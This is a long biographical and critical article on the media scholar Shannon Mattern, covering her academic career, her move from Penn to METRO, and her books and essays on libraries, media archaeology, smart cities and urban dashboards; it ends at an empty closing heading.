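# Shannon Mattern: Academic Career, Books and Public Scholarship

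## Education and academic posts

Shannon Mattern is an American media scholar who studies how libraries, maps, screens and city infrastructure shape what people know. She taught at The New School in New York from 2004 to 2022 and then at the University of Pennsylvania. She has since left Pennsylvania and is now Director of Creative Research at the Metropolitan New York Library Council (METRO), a non-profit network of hundreds of libraries and archives.

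Mattern works in media studies, the academic study of how the means of recording and communicating work and how they affect societies. Its familiar subjects are newspapers, television and social platforms. Mattern has spent most of her career on a less conspicuous one, media infrastructure, which consists of the physical and organisational systems that carry and keep information, from cables and postal tubes to shelves and catalogues. One of her examples is the bookshelf. It holds books in some order and puts some of them within easier reach than others, so whoever designed the shelf and the classification influences what readers find. METRO's *Shannon Mattern*, a staff biography, lists pneumatic tubes, field guides, repair manuals, slide decks and dashboards among the other things she has written about.

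### Studies

Mattern entered Pennsylvania State University as a chemistry student, planning to go to medical school. She found that she preferred her literature classes and finished with a double major in English and communication, as she recalled in *Promiscuous pedagogies*, a May 2024 interview in the architecture magazine KoozArch. Publishing or advertising seemed the likely next step until someone encouraged her, late in her final year, to apply to graduate school. She graduated in 1998, according to the curriculum vitae in the Holcim Foundation's *Shannon Mattern* (2016). The website *Urban Technology* adds that her degree was from Penn State's Schreyer Honors College.

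Mattern did her doctorate in the Department of Culture and Communication at New York University, where she also worked as a senior researcher on a project about media ownership from 1999 to 2001. She told KoozArch that she took classes all over the university, in urban studies, American studies, landscape studies and the history of art and architecture, and probably broke a few curricular guidelines. Her adviser allowed this, and she remains grateful.

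The subject of Mattern's dissertation came out of a conversation with Ray Gastil, then director of the Van Alen Institute, an architecture organisation in New York. She needed a case study, and they discussed Seattle's new central library, which the city had just chosen OMA, the firm of the Dutch architect Rem Koolhaas, to design. In Urban Omnibus' *Precedents for Experimentation*, a 2014 conversation about library design, she said the project interested her because its planners had to decide how much room to give to print and to digital media, and therefore what a library was. It also raised the question of what part libraries play in redeveloping cities. She found the case "very extendable", and it led her to other kinds of media space.

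Her dissertation, *Building Ideologies*, deals with the ideas and values in the library building. She completed it in 2002, two years before the library opened. The IKKM's *Shannon Mattern* (2016), a profile from a research institute in Weimar, names three supervisors. Neil Postman, a media critic, wrote *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, an attack on what television had done to public debate. Jean-Louis Cohen was a historian of modern architecture. Andrew Ross, a cultural critic, had written a book about Celebration, the town that Disney planned in Florida. The committee was unusual for a media studies thesis, but it suited one that combined media and information studies with the history of cities and buildings.

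Mattern's first post after her doctorate was a Mellon postdoctoral fellowship in the History of Art Department at the University of Pennsylvania, from 2002 to 2004. Penn hired her as a professor two decades later.

### The New School

Mattern described The New School to KoozArch as "a progressive, experimental, arts-focused school". Her career there is hard to follow without knowing its several divisions, each of which has its own protocols, schedules and culture. Media studies was part of the School for Public Engagement, which ran the civic and practice-oriented programmes. The Parsons School of Design trained designers, The New School for Social Research included the anthropology department, and Eugene Lang College taught undergraduates.

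She arrived in 2004 as Assistant Professor of Media Studies and became Associate Professor in 2012. The Holcim Foundation also lists her as Director of Graduate Studies from 2006 to 2009, while she was still an assistant professor. Her classes drew students from her own department, Parsons, and the humanities and social sciences.

Mattern became a full professor between 2016 and 2021. She was still an associate professor in April 2016. USC's *Shannon Mattern*, a biography that lists her 2021 book as forthcoming, describes her as Professor of Anthropology at the New School for Social Research. When she was invited to change departments, she was also asked to start a graduate minor in anthropology and design, which meant connecting the social scientists with the design programmes at Parsons. She founded and directed the minor, and later directed the undergraduate major and minor in anthropology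 alongside it. These roles involved working in all four divisions.

Mattern's posts involved more work than their titles suggest. In a biography that UCLA published while she was at Penn, she said she had spent 18.5 years at The New School and served on "well over 100" committees. She told KoozArch that a director who wants students to move between departments has to serve her own department and then barter and collaborate with all the others. She thought the burden fell unevenly. In her experience, the people with time to spend decades on a problem were usually senior white men from an earlier era, while those given a heavy new service role every two or three years could not sustain a long research project. She mentioned a recent report on the gap between women's and men's academic labour but did not name it, so the point rests on her own observations.

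From January to May 2016, Mattern was a Senior Fellow at the IKKM, an institute for media philosophy, with a research project on shelves, desks and other furniture for intellectual work.

Mattern's last year at The New School was 2022, and morale there was low. The pandemic was entering its third year. Doctoral students were realising that they would probably not find permanent academic jobs, and some no longer wanted them. Mattern told KoozArch that administrators had made "some egregiously poor choices". She responded with a course, "Redesigning the Academy", in which students studied the history of universities and the alternatives to them. She had proposed the course before she knew that she was leaving. Penn had been recruiting her for years.

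### Penn and the three professorships

Mattern spent 18.5 years at The New School. If she started there at the beginning of the academic year in 2004, she left around the end of 2022 and arrived at Penn around the start of 2023. The University of Pennsylvania's *Shannon Mattern* gives her full title as Presidential Penn Compact Professor of Cinema and Media Studies. Other biographies reorder the words or omit "Cinema". She also had a secondary appointment in the history of art.

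With that appointment, Mattern had held tenured full professorships in media studies, anthropology and the history of art, which most of her recent biographies mention. Her degrees are in English, communication and media. She came to anthropology in mid-career because the university wanted a link between social science and design. Her ties to art history are older, through Cohen's supervision and the Mellon fellowship, but her chair in it was the secondary part of a joint appointment.

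The titles reflect what she studies more than what she trained in. A bookshelf, for example, has a classification scheme, which interests scholars of media and information, a designed form, which historians of art and architecture can interpret, and users, whose habits an anthropologist would observe. In her plan for the IKKM fellowship, Mattern proposed to combine archival research, analysis of design drawings, and ethnographic fieldwork in libraries, offices and design firms. A scholar working in only one of her three departments would normally do only part of that.

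Mattern has been open about how little of her academic path was planned. She told KoozArch that before every major academic review she had to "retroactively manufacture a cohesive narrative" for her work. She learned to present herself as a "disciplinary mediator", borrowing a central concept from media studies, her own field. People who introduce her at public events often admit that they do not know what to call her, which she enjoys. She thinks disciplines are often historical accidents, produced by political economy, cultural change and national interest, and that hiring lines and budgets then make them look natural. She describes media studies as broad enough to include people who write about anything from geology to computer hardware.

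By her account, Mattern found it harder to work across disciplines at Penn. During her recruitment, people repeatedly told her that interdisciplinarity set Penn apart in the Ivy League, but in the KoozArch interview she said she was "not quite sure what they're referring to". She described a fractured and highly professionalised institution whose budget models and administrative structures made it very difficult to work across divisions. Students, she said, had reason to choose majors that led to large salaries, and degree requirements, internships and pressure to join networking clubs left them little room to follow their curiosity. She added that even the registration software marginalised arts and humanities classes.

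This is the view of one newcomer, who had spent nearly two decades at a very different university, and nobody from Penn took part in the conversation. It has some basis, though, since in her first semester she was already working across two humanities departments, making connections with the design school and helping to reshape a laboratory for all the arts and sciences. She told the magazine that she had done no research for a year and a half because adjusting to so many new things at an unstable time had consumed her. She added that she had begun to think the academy "may no longer be the best platform for me".

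### Leaving the university

Mattern held the Kluge Chair in Modern Culture at the Library of Congress in Washington from January 2025 through the spring, with a project on how furniture and trees shape thought. That summer she was Design Indexer in residence in the library of the Cooper Hewitt, the Smithsonian's design museum in New York, where she studied the many forms of the index.

She still held the Penn professorship when the year began. The Library of Congress' *Kluge Center Welcomes Shannon Mattern and Nelson Tebbe* lists her as both a professor there and a director at METRO, where she had earlier been president of the board. She had left Penn by February 2026, when Swarthmore College's talk notice, *Shannon Mattern Speaks on Library Design Feb. 19*, described both of her university posts in the past tense. *Shannon Mattern*, her contributor page at Places Journal, the online architecture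 and urbanism journal that publishes her long essays, does the same. The Heyman Center's *How to Conduct an Didactic Dismantlement*, an announcement of a talk at Columbia University, shows that she left by choice, referring to "her own recent resignation from a full professorship".

The year was most likely 2025. The Mina Rees Library's *Dr. Shannon Mattern Speaks at Friends of the Library Program*, about a March 2026 talk, credits her with 23 years in academia. She finished her doctorate and began the Mellon fellowship in 2002, and 23 years from then is 2025.

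Many biographies still list Mattern at Penn, including the one on *Team*, the staff page of her own employer, METRO. But that entry refers to her Library of Congress chair in the future tense, so it must date from before the spring of 2025. Penn's profile of her also describes the chair as upcoming.

The Heyman Center notice says Mattern will tell her audience about the "deeds" that defined her resignation, but it does not list them. METRO's *A City of Convivial Study*, her essay on learning outside universities, attacks American higher education in general but does not mention Penn. She writes that universities have become sports and property businesses, that private-equity managers and technology executives dominate their boards, and that their leaders leave basic decisions to consultants and educational technology firms. Her remark to KoozArch about the academy is the nearest thing to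 an explanation in print, but she made it at least seven months before she left and did not say then that she was leaving.

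## The books and the historical method behind them

Mattern wrote three books for the University of Minnesota Press while she was at The New School. The first, from 2007, extends her doctoral work on Seattle's library to central libraries across the United States. In the other two, from 2015 and 2017, she turns from libraries to cities and covers several thousand years of history. Her fourth book, *A City Is Not a Computer* (2021), grew out of her essays for Places Journal.

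### The New Downtown Library

American cities built a series of large central libraries in the 1990s and early 2000s, just as the internet gave people reason to doubt that they needed them. In *The New Downtown Library* (2007), Mattern asks how cities and their architects decided, under those conditions, what a library should hold and whom it should serve. Andrew Cuthbert, a planner who reviewed the book for the Canadian urban magazine Spacing, opens with Koolhaas's 1999 remark, made while designing the Seattle library, that the legitimacy of the library was in question. The publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, lists libraries in fifteen places, from Brooklyn and Chicago to Salt Lake City and Toledo.

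In *The New Downtown Library*, Mattern compares buildings by theme instead of describing each in turn, as Rowan (2008) explained in a review for the magazine *Public Libraries*. The themes include the gap between what staff, the public, local government and architects each expected, the effect of a big project on its downtown, the division between public and private space, and the practical demands of running a large library.

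Cuthbert picks out three of the cases. In Phoenix, teenagers took part in the design and got a whole floor, which became a popular place to spend time. Denver removed many of its information desks and sent librarians with headsets out among the visitors. In San Francisco, the design team became so enthusiastic about digital media that the building had too little room for the books.

Cuthbert concludes from cases like these that good libraries come out of a process that involves all the users, including staff. The Phoenix case supports this. The San Francisco case supports it less clearly, since he blames a fashion for digital media there and does not mention anyone the designers failed to consult. Mattern learned a good deal from people design committees tend to overlook. She told Urban Omnibus that loading-dock workers and the staff who re-shelved books often understood a library building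 better than the mayor or the library's executives.

Her broader argument in the book is that form affects how a reader takes in a text, even when the words are the same, as with a novel on paper and on a screen, and that a library is one of the few places that offer people many forms at once. Cuthbert accepts this, has no serious complaint, and finishes the book convinced that the library is still legitimate.

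### Deep Mapping the Media City

Mattern's *Deep Mapping the Media City* (2015) runs to about fifty pages. It began as a conference keynote in Helsinki, and Minnesota published it in Forerunners, a series for unfinished thinking that the press calls "gray literature". Mattern opens with the novelist William Gibson's 1993 *Wired* report on Singapore, which described sensor loops under the streets and traffic lights that constantly adjusted to the flow of cars. Two decades later, IBM, Cisco and others were working with cities such as Rio de Janeiro and Helsinki on what people called the smart city, which relies on sensors, networks and data analysis to run services and guide decisions.

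Mattern argues that cities have been "mediated, and intelligent, for millennia", whereas the phrase "smart city" suggests that they used to be stupid. People have always needed some means of communication to know and govern a city, and she counts all of these means as urban media, including walls, voices, print and digital networks.

Most scholars had begun the history of the mediated city with the camera. Eric Gordon wrote that the city had always been a mediated construct, but his account started at the end of the nineteenth century. Scott McQuire went back to the middle of that century. Mattern goes back to Eridu and Uruk, in ancient Mesopotamia. She also sides with historians such as Lewis Mumford, who thought that villages became cities partly because people needed to communicate and hold ceremonies, not only because trade grew.

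Her method is closely related to media archaeology, a branch of media studies that recovers old and forgotten technologies to question the idea of steady technical progress. Its practitioners mostly use "archaeology" as a metaphor, and two of them, Erkki Huhtamo and Jussi Parikka, warned readers not to confuse their field with actual archaeology. Mattern encourages mixing the two, because archaeologists know how to survey a site and reason from incomplete remains. Some archaeologists have also come to doubt that the past divides neatly into layers. She cites Christopher Witmore, who objects to sorting the past into separate, successive periods when things from different periods go on working side by side.

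### How to make a deep map

Mattern took the term "deep map" from the archaeologists Mike Pearson and Michael Shanks, who wanted to record a place by combining documents with memoir, oral testimony and natural history. She uses it for tracing the layers of old and new media that coexist in one place. Her examples imply a procedure, though she does not set it out in numbered steps.

The mapmaker first chooses a site, or a network that passes through one. In Urban Media Archaeology, a graduate studio at The New School, Mattern's students chose subjects such as the vanished cinemas of Greenpoint, Brooklyn, telephone switching stations, and the geography of carrier pigeons.

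The next step is to inventory the media at the site. These include both objects, such as cables, pneumatic tubes and inscriptions, and rules. Mattern follows the sociologist Susan Leigh Star in counting technical standards, classification systems and bureaucratic forms as infrastructure, and she adds zoning and building codes, which affect where anyone can put a cable. Every layer needs its own dates, because networks age at different speeds.

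Once the layers are dated, the mapmaker can look for places where an older one still shapes a newer one. Telecommunications provide the clearest case. Digging to lay fibre-optic cable is expensive. The geographers Stephen Graham and Simon Marvin, whom Mattern quotes, found that companies avoid this expense by threading fibre through existing water, gas and sewage ducts, and by following railways, roads and waterways between cities. A new network therefore follows the routes of older ones. This is path dependency, in which earlier choices make some later ones much cheaper than others.

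The older services may also survive for a long time. The historian Richard John found that the telegraph supplemented the post, and the telephone supplemented the telegraph, without making either obsolete. A deep map of a business district would show the postal route, the telegraph office, the telephone exchange and the fibre duct as separate layers with overlapping dates. Where their routes coincide, cost is the likely reason. If a district has old ducts but no fibre, there must be another reason, perhaps who owns the ducts or which customers the company wants. Mattern has good evidence for the general pattern, though it comes from geographers and historians, not from a deep map.

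The mapmaker also has to go and look, because archives and official maps are not enough. Surveyors call this ground truthing. The architects Michael Chen and Justin Snider collected official data on mobile-phone antennas, then walked the streets to confirm that the antennas were there. Fieldwork can also reveal what no company would put on a map. Someone may live directly above a cable and have no connection to it, much as a house beside a motorway can be miles from the nearest ramp. In many cities residents build unofficial connections, and the only way to learn about them is to ask the residents.

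Mattern wants the mapmaker to listen, touch and smell as well as look. A printing district in Seoul smells of ink and paper, and a square or hall still has some of the acoustics that speakers once dealt with. This is the most speculative part of the method. Diane Favro and Christopher Johanson, who built a digital model of funeral processions in the Roman Forum, admitted nobody can prove that ancient Romans experienced light as people do now. They wanted a citation for every sensory layer of such a model. Mattern accepts speculation on similar terms, as a way to imagine what a city was like without making definitive claims.

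The finished map should let its users switch layers on and off. Mattern's students had trouble with this in practice, because the mapping platform she had developed with colleagues at Parsons required exact days and times for events that historians can date only roughly. But as projects accumulated on the shared map over four years, the students found that their separate histories crossed at particular places. By the time the book came out, the platform was "hibernating".

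In Archinect's *Book Review* of June 2015, Nicholas Korody called the argument compelling and refreshingly lucid, but the book "a bit too brief". His criticism has some merit, since much of the last chapter surveys other people's maps, several of which Mattern finds inadequate, and she never works through a deep map of one city from start to finish.

### Code and Clay, Data and Dirt

The full-length treatment, *Code and Clay, Data and Dirt* (2017), came two years later. In his *Spacing* review, Erick Villagomez describes its four chapters, which run roughly backwards in time, as an excavator would work down through layers. The first covers radio, the telegraph and the telephone, and their effects on buildings and on how far cities spread. The second covers print, from architectural treatises and guidebooks to posters on lampposts. The third is about writing on clay and stone. The last is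 about the voice, and its examples include the Greek agora and Arab cities centred on mosques.

The chapter on clay describes how people in the earliest cities built with mud and also wrote on it. Clay tablets held the records that trade and government depended on, and walls made of much the same material could also carry writing. Mattern follows the material forward to standardised bricks, concrete and graffiti.

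In her introduction, she makes the general claim that cities and media have served as one another's "infrastructures". A scholar of infrastructure quotes the introduction at length in Velcro City's *Media archaeology with dirty hands*. Streets gave newspapers their delivery routes, for example, and printed guidebooks changed how visitors moved through the streets. She also asks whether planners really paid no attention to the quality of life before they had the data to measure it. The Velcro City blogger admired her for criticising smart cities without hectoring.

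One passage discusses the ancient arch at Palmyra in Syria. After its destruction, a replica made with digital tools was exhibited in London. Mattern asks who benefits when Western universities and technology companies turn part of a non-Western city into a media object and then decide where it goes. Restorers had already worked on the arch in 1930, so the replica reproduced it at one moment in a very long history of damage and repair.

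Villagomez had looked forward to the book and was not disappointed. *Leonardo*, a journal of art and technology, reviewed it twice. According to The New School, one of the reviewers was Jussi Parikka, the media archaeologist who had warned against taking the word archaeology literally. He probably wrote the longer review, *Review of Code and Clay, Data and Dirt*, which praises the book's range and its broad idea of media, but finds the journey from New York to Bethlehem and from Los Angeles to Mecca "almost too dizzying" and some of the examples anecdotal. The shorter one, *Review of Code + Clay, Data + Dirt*, recommends the book as popular reading, "without an academic pretence".

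The complaint about anecdotes is serious, though mildly worded. Fibre that runs through an old duct shows that an earlier network shaped the route of a later one in the same ground. Examples from Baghdad, London and Mecca can show that people in all three cities used walls and voices to communicate, but not that one practice led to another. Mattern's case for inheritance is strongest where she stays in one place, which she can rarely do in a book that covers five thousand years in under three hundred pages.

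*Code and Clay* won two prizes. The Media Ecology Association's *Past Awards* lists it as the winner of the 2019 Dorothy Lee Award for Outstanding Scholarship in the Ecology of Culture. Media ecology studies media as environments that shape the people who live in them. It is the tradition of Neil Postman, one of Mattern's doctoral supervisors, whose work the association honoured in 2000. The book also won the Anne Friedberg Innovative Scholarship Award from the Society for Cinema and Media Studies, although film is a minor subject in it. Penn's profile of Mattern lists this award without a year.

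### Can a wall be a medium?

Mattern's history depends on calling walls, bricks and voices media. Most people don't use the word that way, but her usage helps to explain the past. Someone who thinks of a public square as a medium for speech, rather than as open space to be measured, will ask how far a voice carried, which surfaces reflected the sound, and who stood too far away to hear. The answers bear on who could take part in politics, and historians can get some of them from ruins even though the speeches are gone.

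It is hard to decide what should not count as a medium. Every wall reflects sound, and anyone with chalk can write on one. If that is enough to make a wall a medium, then everything solid in a city is one too, and the word no longer distinguishes some parts of the city from others.

Star's account of infrastructure offers a way around this, because she treats infrastructure as a relationship rather than a kind of thing. Rails are infrastructure for a passenger, but for a railway engineer they are the job. Similarly, a wall is a medium for the person who reads the decree on it, but only a support for the person whose roof it holds up. The definition then rules out some uses of an object, but hardly any objects entirely. Mattern relies on a similar distinction in *Deep Mapping*, where she writes that media networks depend on other systems, such as electricity and chilled water. Under this distinction,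 a water main does not become a medium just because a data centre needs it.

She is less strict in *Code and Clay*, where, as the blog Velcro City observes, media and infrastructure overlap considerably. The blogger likes the book but wants a narrower category, "concrete" infrastructure, for the basic supply systems that everything else in a city depends on. Anyone who studies a district's water supply would probably want that category too.

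"Intelligent" is a harder word to defend than "media". Mattern locates a city's intelligence in its laws, institutions, cables and street patterns, and Uruk had plenty of intelligence in that sense. But the traffic lights that Gibson saw in Singapore measured the traffic and changed in response without anyone deciding at the time, whereas an inscription stays the same until someone recuts it. Her history refutes the idea that cities had no organised knowledge before computers, but it is a much weaker answer to a vendor who claims only that the new system reacts faster.

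Her suggestion about the origin of cities has a similar limit. Early clay tablets recorded trade, so the Mesopotamian evidence for the role of communication is largely also evidence for the role of economics. It supports her cautious version, that cities did not arise from economic causes alone, but it would not support replacing the economic explanation.

### Furniture and trees

After *Deep Mapping*, Mattern also began to work at a much smaller scale. In "Intellectual Furnishings", her 2016 project at the IKKM, she set out to study how furniture design affects knowledge, politics and feeling. Her planned examples included the boxes that held papyrus scrolls in ancient archives, the chains that tied medieval books to their lecterns, the CD towers of the 1990s and computer server racks.

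She introduced the project with *Provenance*, a 2013 video by the artist Amie Siegel. Siegel follows chairs, desks and bookcases that Pierre Jeanneret designed in the 1950s for the Indian city of Chandigarh. A restored bookcase displays art books in a rich person's home, while the same model sags under bundles of forms tied with string in a Chandigarh government office. Mattern takes this to show that furniture frames different kinds of intellectual work. But since the same design suits both rooms, the difference could equally come from the owners and the setting. The chained book is better evidence for her claim, because a reader had to go to it and could compare it only with whatever was within reach.

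Several essays came out of this research. In "Before BILLY", a short history of the bookcase for *Harvard Design Magazine*, Mattern starts with her childhood home, where new shelves kept appearing for her brother's model aeroplanes and her mother's canned peaches. "Sharing is Tables" (2017) covers the furniture in technology companies' offices, including the eighteen-foot tables at Apple's headquarters. Mattern argues that chairs and tables in Silicon Valley often press workers into "compulsory community", commitment and competition. She also wrote about desks with secret compartments for the journal *Amodern*, and "Furnishing Intelligence" for the architecture journal *Perspecta*.

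She was still working on furniture in 2025, now together with trees, but the Library of Congress did not explain the connection in its announcement. She had not published a book on either subject by July 2026, when her contributor page at Places Journal still listed *A City Is Not a Computer* as her most recent.

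## The Places Journal essays and the case against the city as computer

Mattern has written for Places Journal since about 2012. Her contributor page lists 33 items, on subjects including plexiglass, fountains, the data in ice and rocks, and the border. A typical essay combines a visit to a place, a history of what she found there, and criticism of how people use it now. For an essay on Toronto's waterfront, she toured a developer's showroom, traced public participation in planning back to Scotland around 1900, and ended with a series of warnings to communities. The proportions vary, and her essay on dashboards has a lot of history and no visit.

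In *Interfacing Urban Intelligence* (Places Journal, 2014), Mattern argued that technology companies saw the residents of smart cities mainly as sources of data and as consumers who needed directions. A resident could report a missed rubbish collection but had no right to know what happened to her personal data when she drove through a toll booth. Mattern also criticized control rooms for dividing a city into separate services, each with its own box on a screen, a practice she called "widgetization". Some parts of a city, such as its beauty, might never be machine-readable. Three years later she turned these criticisms into a general argument.

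### The 2017 essay

In June 2016 Y Combinator, the start-up investor behind Airbnb and Dropbox, announced that it would study how to build cities from scratch. The project's first hire was Ben Huh, who had founded a business based on cat pictures. Y Combinator asked what a city should optimise for and what its key performance indicators should be.

Sidewalk Labs, the urban technology division of Google's parent company Alphabet, was further along. It had invested in a partner in New York's public Wi-Fi kiosks, and transport experiments in Columbus, Ohio, used its software. Its founder, Dan Doctoroff, wanted to know what a city built "from the internet up" would look like. He argued that the steam engine, the electricity grid and the car had each transformed cities, that little had changed since the Second World War, and that his company should speed up the next transformation.

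*A City Is Not a Computer* began as a book chapter for another group of editors, who had asked Mattern to write about the city as an information-processing machine. She recalled on Streetsblog USA's *Talking Headways Podcast* that she sent them "the opposite of what they asked for". Places Journal published the essay in February 2017.

Mattern concedes at the start, as she does in her books, that cities have always stored and passed on information, drawing mainly on Lewis Mumford. When the wandering rulers of medieval Europe settled in capitals, Mumford wrote, they installed clerks, who needed somewhere to keep the deeds, tax records and fines. The Uffizi in Florence, now an art museum, was an office block for this kind of work. Mumford thought a city's greatest gift was its capacity to hand a complex culture from one generation to the next. Mattern agrees that a city is an information processor,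 "but it is also more than that".

Her "more" includes knowledge that people carry in their bodies and habits, an idea she takes from the performance scholar Diana Taylor, whose examples include dance, ritual, cooking and sport. It also includes what can be learned from physical surroundings, such as rust, shadows or the wear on an old staircase. Even written records contain more than their text. A historian can learn from who put an archive together, how they arranged it and what they left out, none of which would turn up in a search of the documents for facts.

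The case against computation is stronger as a claim about skill and judgement than as a claim about what machines can record. A city could fix a sensor to the staircase and measure the wear to the millimetre, but the measurement would not settle whether to replace the stair or leave it alone because people are fond of it. Anyone can film a dance, but watching the film would not make a person able to dance. Mattern leans the same way in her conclusion, where she rejects models that "delegate critical, often ethical decisions to the machine".

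Mattern argues that the metaphor of the city as a computer matters even though nobody takes it literally, because metaphors lead to technical models that designers use, and their designs affect both politics and the physical city. An official who thinks of the city as a computer will look for inputs to measure and outputs to optimise, and will tend to overlook a problem that has neither. She compares this with neuroscience, where critics such as the psychologist Robert Epstein complain that researchers have built grand predictions on the idea that the brain is a computer. Earlier generations had compared the brain to hydraulic machines.

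Mattern's essay does not follow any one policy along this whole chain. Y Combinator's project had by then produced two blog posts. She gives better evidence in an essay from two years earlier, which examines a device that city governments were already using.

### The urban dashboard

An urban dashboard is a screen or control room that shows a city's condition through a chosen set of indicators. Places Journal's *Mission Control* (2015) starts with the best-known one, the operations centre that IBM designed for Rio de Janeiro. Its wall of screens combined rainfall, crime statistics, car accidents, power failures and other data from 30 city agencies. In Baltimore, department heads had to stand before a wall of screens and account for their units' performance. The mayor of London had a panel of twelve iPads.

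The first dashboards, in the 1840s, were boards on the front of carriages that stopped horses from kicking mud onto the passengers. Mattern uses the mud as a metaphor for everything a modern dashboard keeps out. She then traces the history of dashboard instruments. The Model T Ford of 1908 came with a single gauge, for electric current, and drivers checked the fuel by dipping a stick in the tank. By the late 1920s, pilots flew too fast, too high and too often in fog to trust their senses, so their lives depended on the instrument panel.

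Dashboards suit aircraft because everyone on board wants the same thing from the altimeter. Cities are harder, probably because their residents want different and sometimes incompatible things, so whoever chooses what a city's dashboard shows is making a political decision. As Mattern describes it, officials decide which variables matter, find a way to measure them, and leave out whatever they cannot measure. Over time the indicators become the accepted account of how the city is doing. Michigan's state dashboard put a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside each measure but gave little detail on how it was calculated.

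Acting only on what the screen shows can also be dangerous. Mattern borrows an example from the urban writer Adam Greenfield, in which a mayor sees that fires are more common in poor neighbourhoods and decides to clear out the poor, although something else may be causing both the fires and the poverty.

Public transport, which Mattern does not use as an example, shows how a good punctuality score can hide a large loss of riders. In 2020 the New York subway's average weekday punctuality was 88.6 per cent, "the highest in recent history", according to Mass Transit's *MTA releases full-year performance review across agencies*. The MTA, which runs the subway, announced that its performance measures had improved to "historic levels" (MTA, 2021). But subway ridership was 8 per cent of its 2019 level in April 2020 and only 31 per cent by the end of the year, according to MTA's *Subway and bus ridership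 during the pandemic*.

The improvement in punctuality was genuine, because the pandemic had emptied the trains and the agency had replaced more than 900 signal timers. But punctuality measures only how the trains run, and a dashboard that tracked nothing else would have shown the subway having an excellent year.

A better indicator can fix part of this. *Memo to MTA Board*, by the advocacy group TransitCenter, criticises another of the authority's measures for ignoring how many riders a delay affects. Boston's transit agency, the MBTA, already accounts for ridership in many of its standards. Its *Service Delivery Policy Fall 2023 Report* (2024) explains that busy routes and stops count more towards the overall score than quiet ones.

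Suppose one line carries 9,000 people a day and is on time for 70 per cent of trips, while another carries 1,000 and is on time for 95 per cent. The plain average is 82.5 per cent. Weighted by riders, it is 72.5 per cent, which is closer to what most people experience. But if 8,000 riders then stop using the less punctual line, the weighted score rises to 82.5 per cent without any train running better. The agency therefore has to show ridership too, as Boston's report does, as a percentage of the 2019 figure. This supports Mattern's point that an indicator leaves things out, but it is also an argument for better dashboards.

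Her own model is a tower in Edinburgh that the Scottish planner Patrick Geddes bought in 1892. Its top floor had a camera obscura, a device that projects a live image of the surroundings. Visitors looked at the city there and from the roof, then walked down through exhibitions on Edinburgh, Scotland, the empire, Europe and the world. On the way they passed surveying and weather instruments, which showed them how people had gathered the knowledge on display. Mattern thinks today's dashboards don't show how their data was gathered. But a tower like Geddes's would be a slow way to learn about emergencies such as a flooded main road, which Rio's operations centre exists partly to handle.

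### Replies from the people who build dashboards

Rob Kitchin, a geographer who worked on Dublin's dashboard, suggested the history of dashboards to Mattern as a subject, and he shares many of her doubts. But Kitchin, Coletta and McArdle (2017), in *Urban informatics, governmentality and the logics of urban control*, show that cities use dashboards in different ways. In Baltimore, managers met every week to review departments, set targets and discipline those that underachieved. Cities in Flanders share a set of nearly 200 indicators but treat them as background to read alongside other information. The Dublin team set no targets, but it could not fully control how others used the data, and the authors admit that campaigners and politicians still use it to judge the city's administration.

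They also report that about 400 people worked at the Rio centre in three shifts, that members of the public could visit, and that each agency kept its own control room elsewhere. The centre was mainly a place for agencies to coordinate rather than to govern the city through a screen.

The Dublin traffic system that Kitchin and colleagues describe is a good test of Mattern's warning about leaving ethical decisions to machines. Sensors under the road count the cars at a junction, and software adjusts the next cycle of the lights every minute or so, too often for people to do it by hand. But people decided that buses should get priority and that pedestrians should not normally have to wait more than about 80 seconds to cross. Staff can override the software, but both must stay within safety limits. The software makes thousands of small adjustments under a few rules that people set, and residents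 can argue about those rules if they know what they are.

London's dashboard came from a research centre at University College London. In *A perspective on city dashboards*, Michael Batty of that centre describes it as a proof of concept, with no guarantee of being useful. He notes that live data on the weather or the trains are fairly neutral but give little help in judging how well a city is doing. That requires someone to combine and classify the data for a purpose, which introduces the biases that critics worry about. Batty thought one could be forgiven for concluding that "hype and spin" had dominated the use of dashboards so far, and he wanted proper evaluations of them. His limited defence of dashboards is compatible with most of what Mattern wrote.

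### Sidewalk Toronto

In 2017 Sidewalk Labs won the bid to plan Quayside, a 12-acre site on Toronto's waterfront, for a public body created by three levels of government. In March 2019 Mattern visited the company's workspace there, a former fish-processing plant painted bright blue, and she described it in *Post-It Note City* (Places Journal, 2020).

The place looked improvised, with plywood, sawhorse tables and a cardboard apartment on which visitors had stuck notes. One visitor had written that the corridor was too narrow for a wheelchair. At a mint-green table, visitors could turn wooden knobs to change the height and density of an imaginary neighbourhood, then press a happy or a sad face. Mattern thought the childlike controls disguised the tool's purpose. The company planned to use machine learning to generate millions of planning scenarios and score them on "quality of life", and she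 wanted to know whose quality of life that meant.

She noticed a sensor high in a corner. According to a friendly sign, it might take a low-resolution image of anyone in the area, and the system would remove identifying details at once. Visitors had no way to opt out. They therefore participated both by writing comments on cards, which the company was free to ignore, and by walking in, which supplied data.

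Mattern calls the misuse of maps and other planning tools to give an appearance of democracy "mapwashing". Planners she interviewed had seen it elsewhere. Fernando Canteli de Castro, who had worked on public workshops for New York City, told her that residents covered large maps with stickers and notes that planners found hard to use and that rarely influenced the project.

Her evidence is mixed. Sidewalk's engineers tried using cameras to study public spaces and decided that human observers were better. The company also wanted to expand from 12 acres to 190, but political pressure made it retreat. The public did have influence in Toronto, though apparently more through politics than through the comment cards.

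Sidewalk Labs abandoned the Toronto project in May 2020, soon after the essay came out, and Doctoroff blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic. Reviewers of Mattern's next book treated the project as a failure of data-driven planning. Opposition had certainly made it harder, but Sidewalk Labs never built the neighbourhood, so the cancellation is poor evidence of how residents would have fared.

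### Machine maps and personal data

Between the computer essay and the Toronto one, Mattern also wrote about machine mapping and personal data in two essays, "Mapping's Intelligent Agents" and "Databodies in Codespace". In Places Journal, she connected the two subjects through Replica, a company that grew out of Sidewalk Labs. Replica used mobile-phone data, stripped of identifying details, to model how people travel, then applied the patterns to an artificial population based on the census. City agencies could use the results to study commuting or cycling, although questions remained about where the data came from and how well the company protected privacy.

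She also reported a more basic complaint from critics of digital mapping in Indigenous and marginalised communities. The software makes people represent a place as points, lines and areas, which work better for property boundaries than for most other relationships with land.

Machines can also miss things that are physically in front of them. In The Overhead Wire's *(Unedited) Podcast Transcript 365*, a January 2022 interview, Mattern recalled reading that the sensors on self-driving cars in Australia had trouble with kangaroos because nobody had trained the software on how they move. More training could correct that fault, but better data would not remove her objection to treating "smartness" as a goal in itself. She said that a smart system works on the present and the near future, whereas the Indigenous artist Suzanne Kite, who works on artificial intelligence, had encouraged Mattern's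 students to consider the effects of a design seven generations ahead.

Mattern does not want cities to stop using data. In the same interview, she said large datasets are a good way to find broad trends, which researchers can then investigate in person.

### From essays to a book

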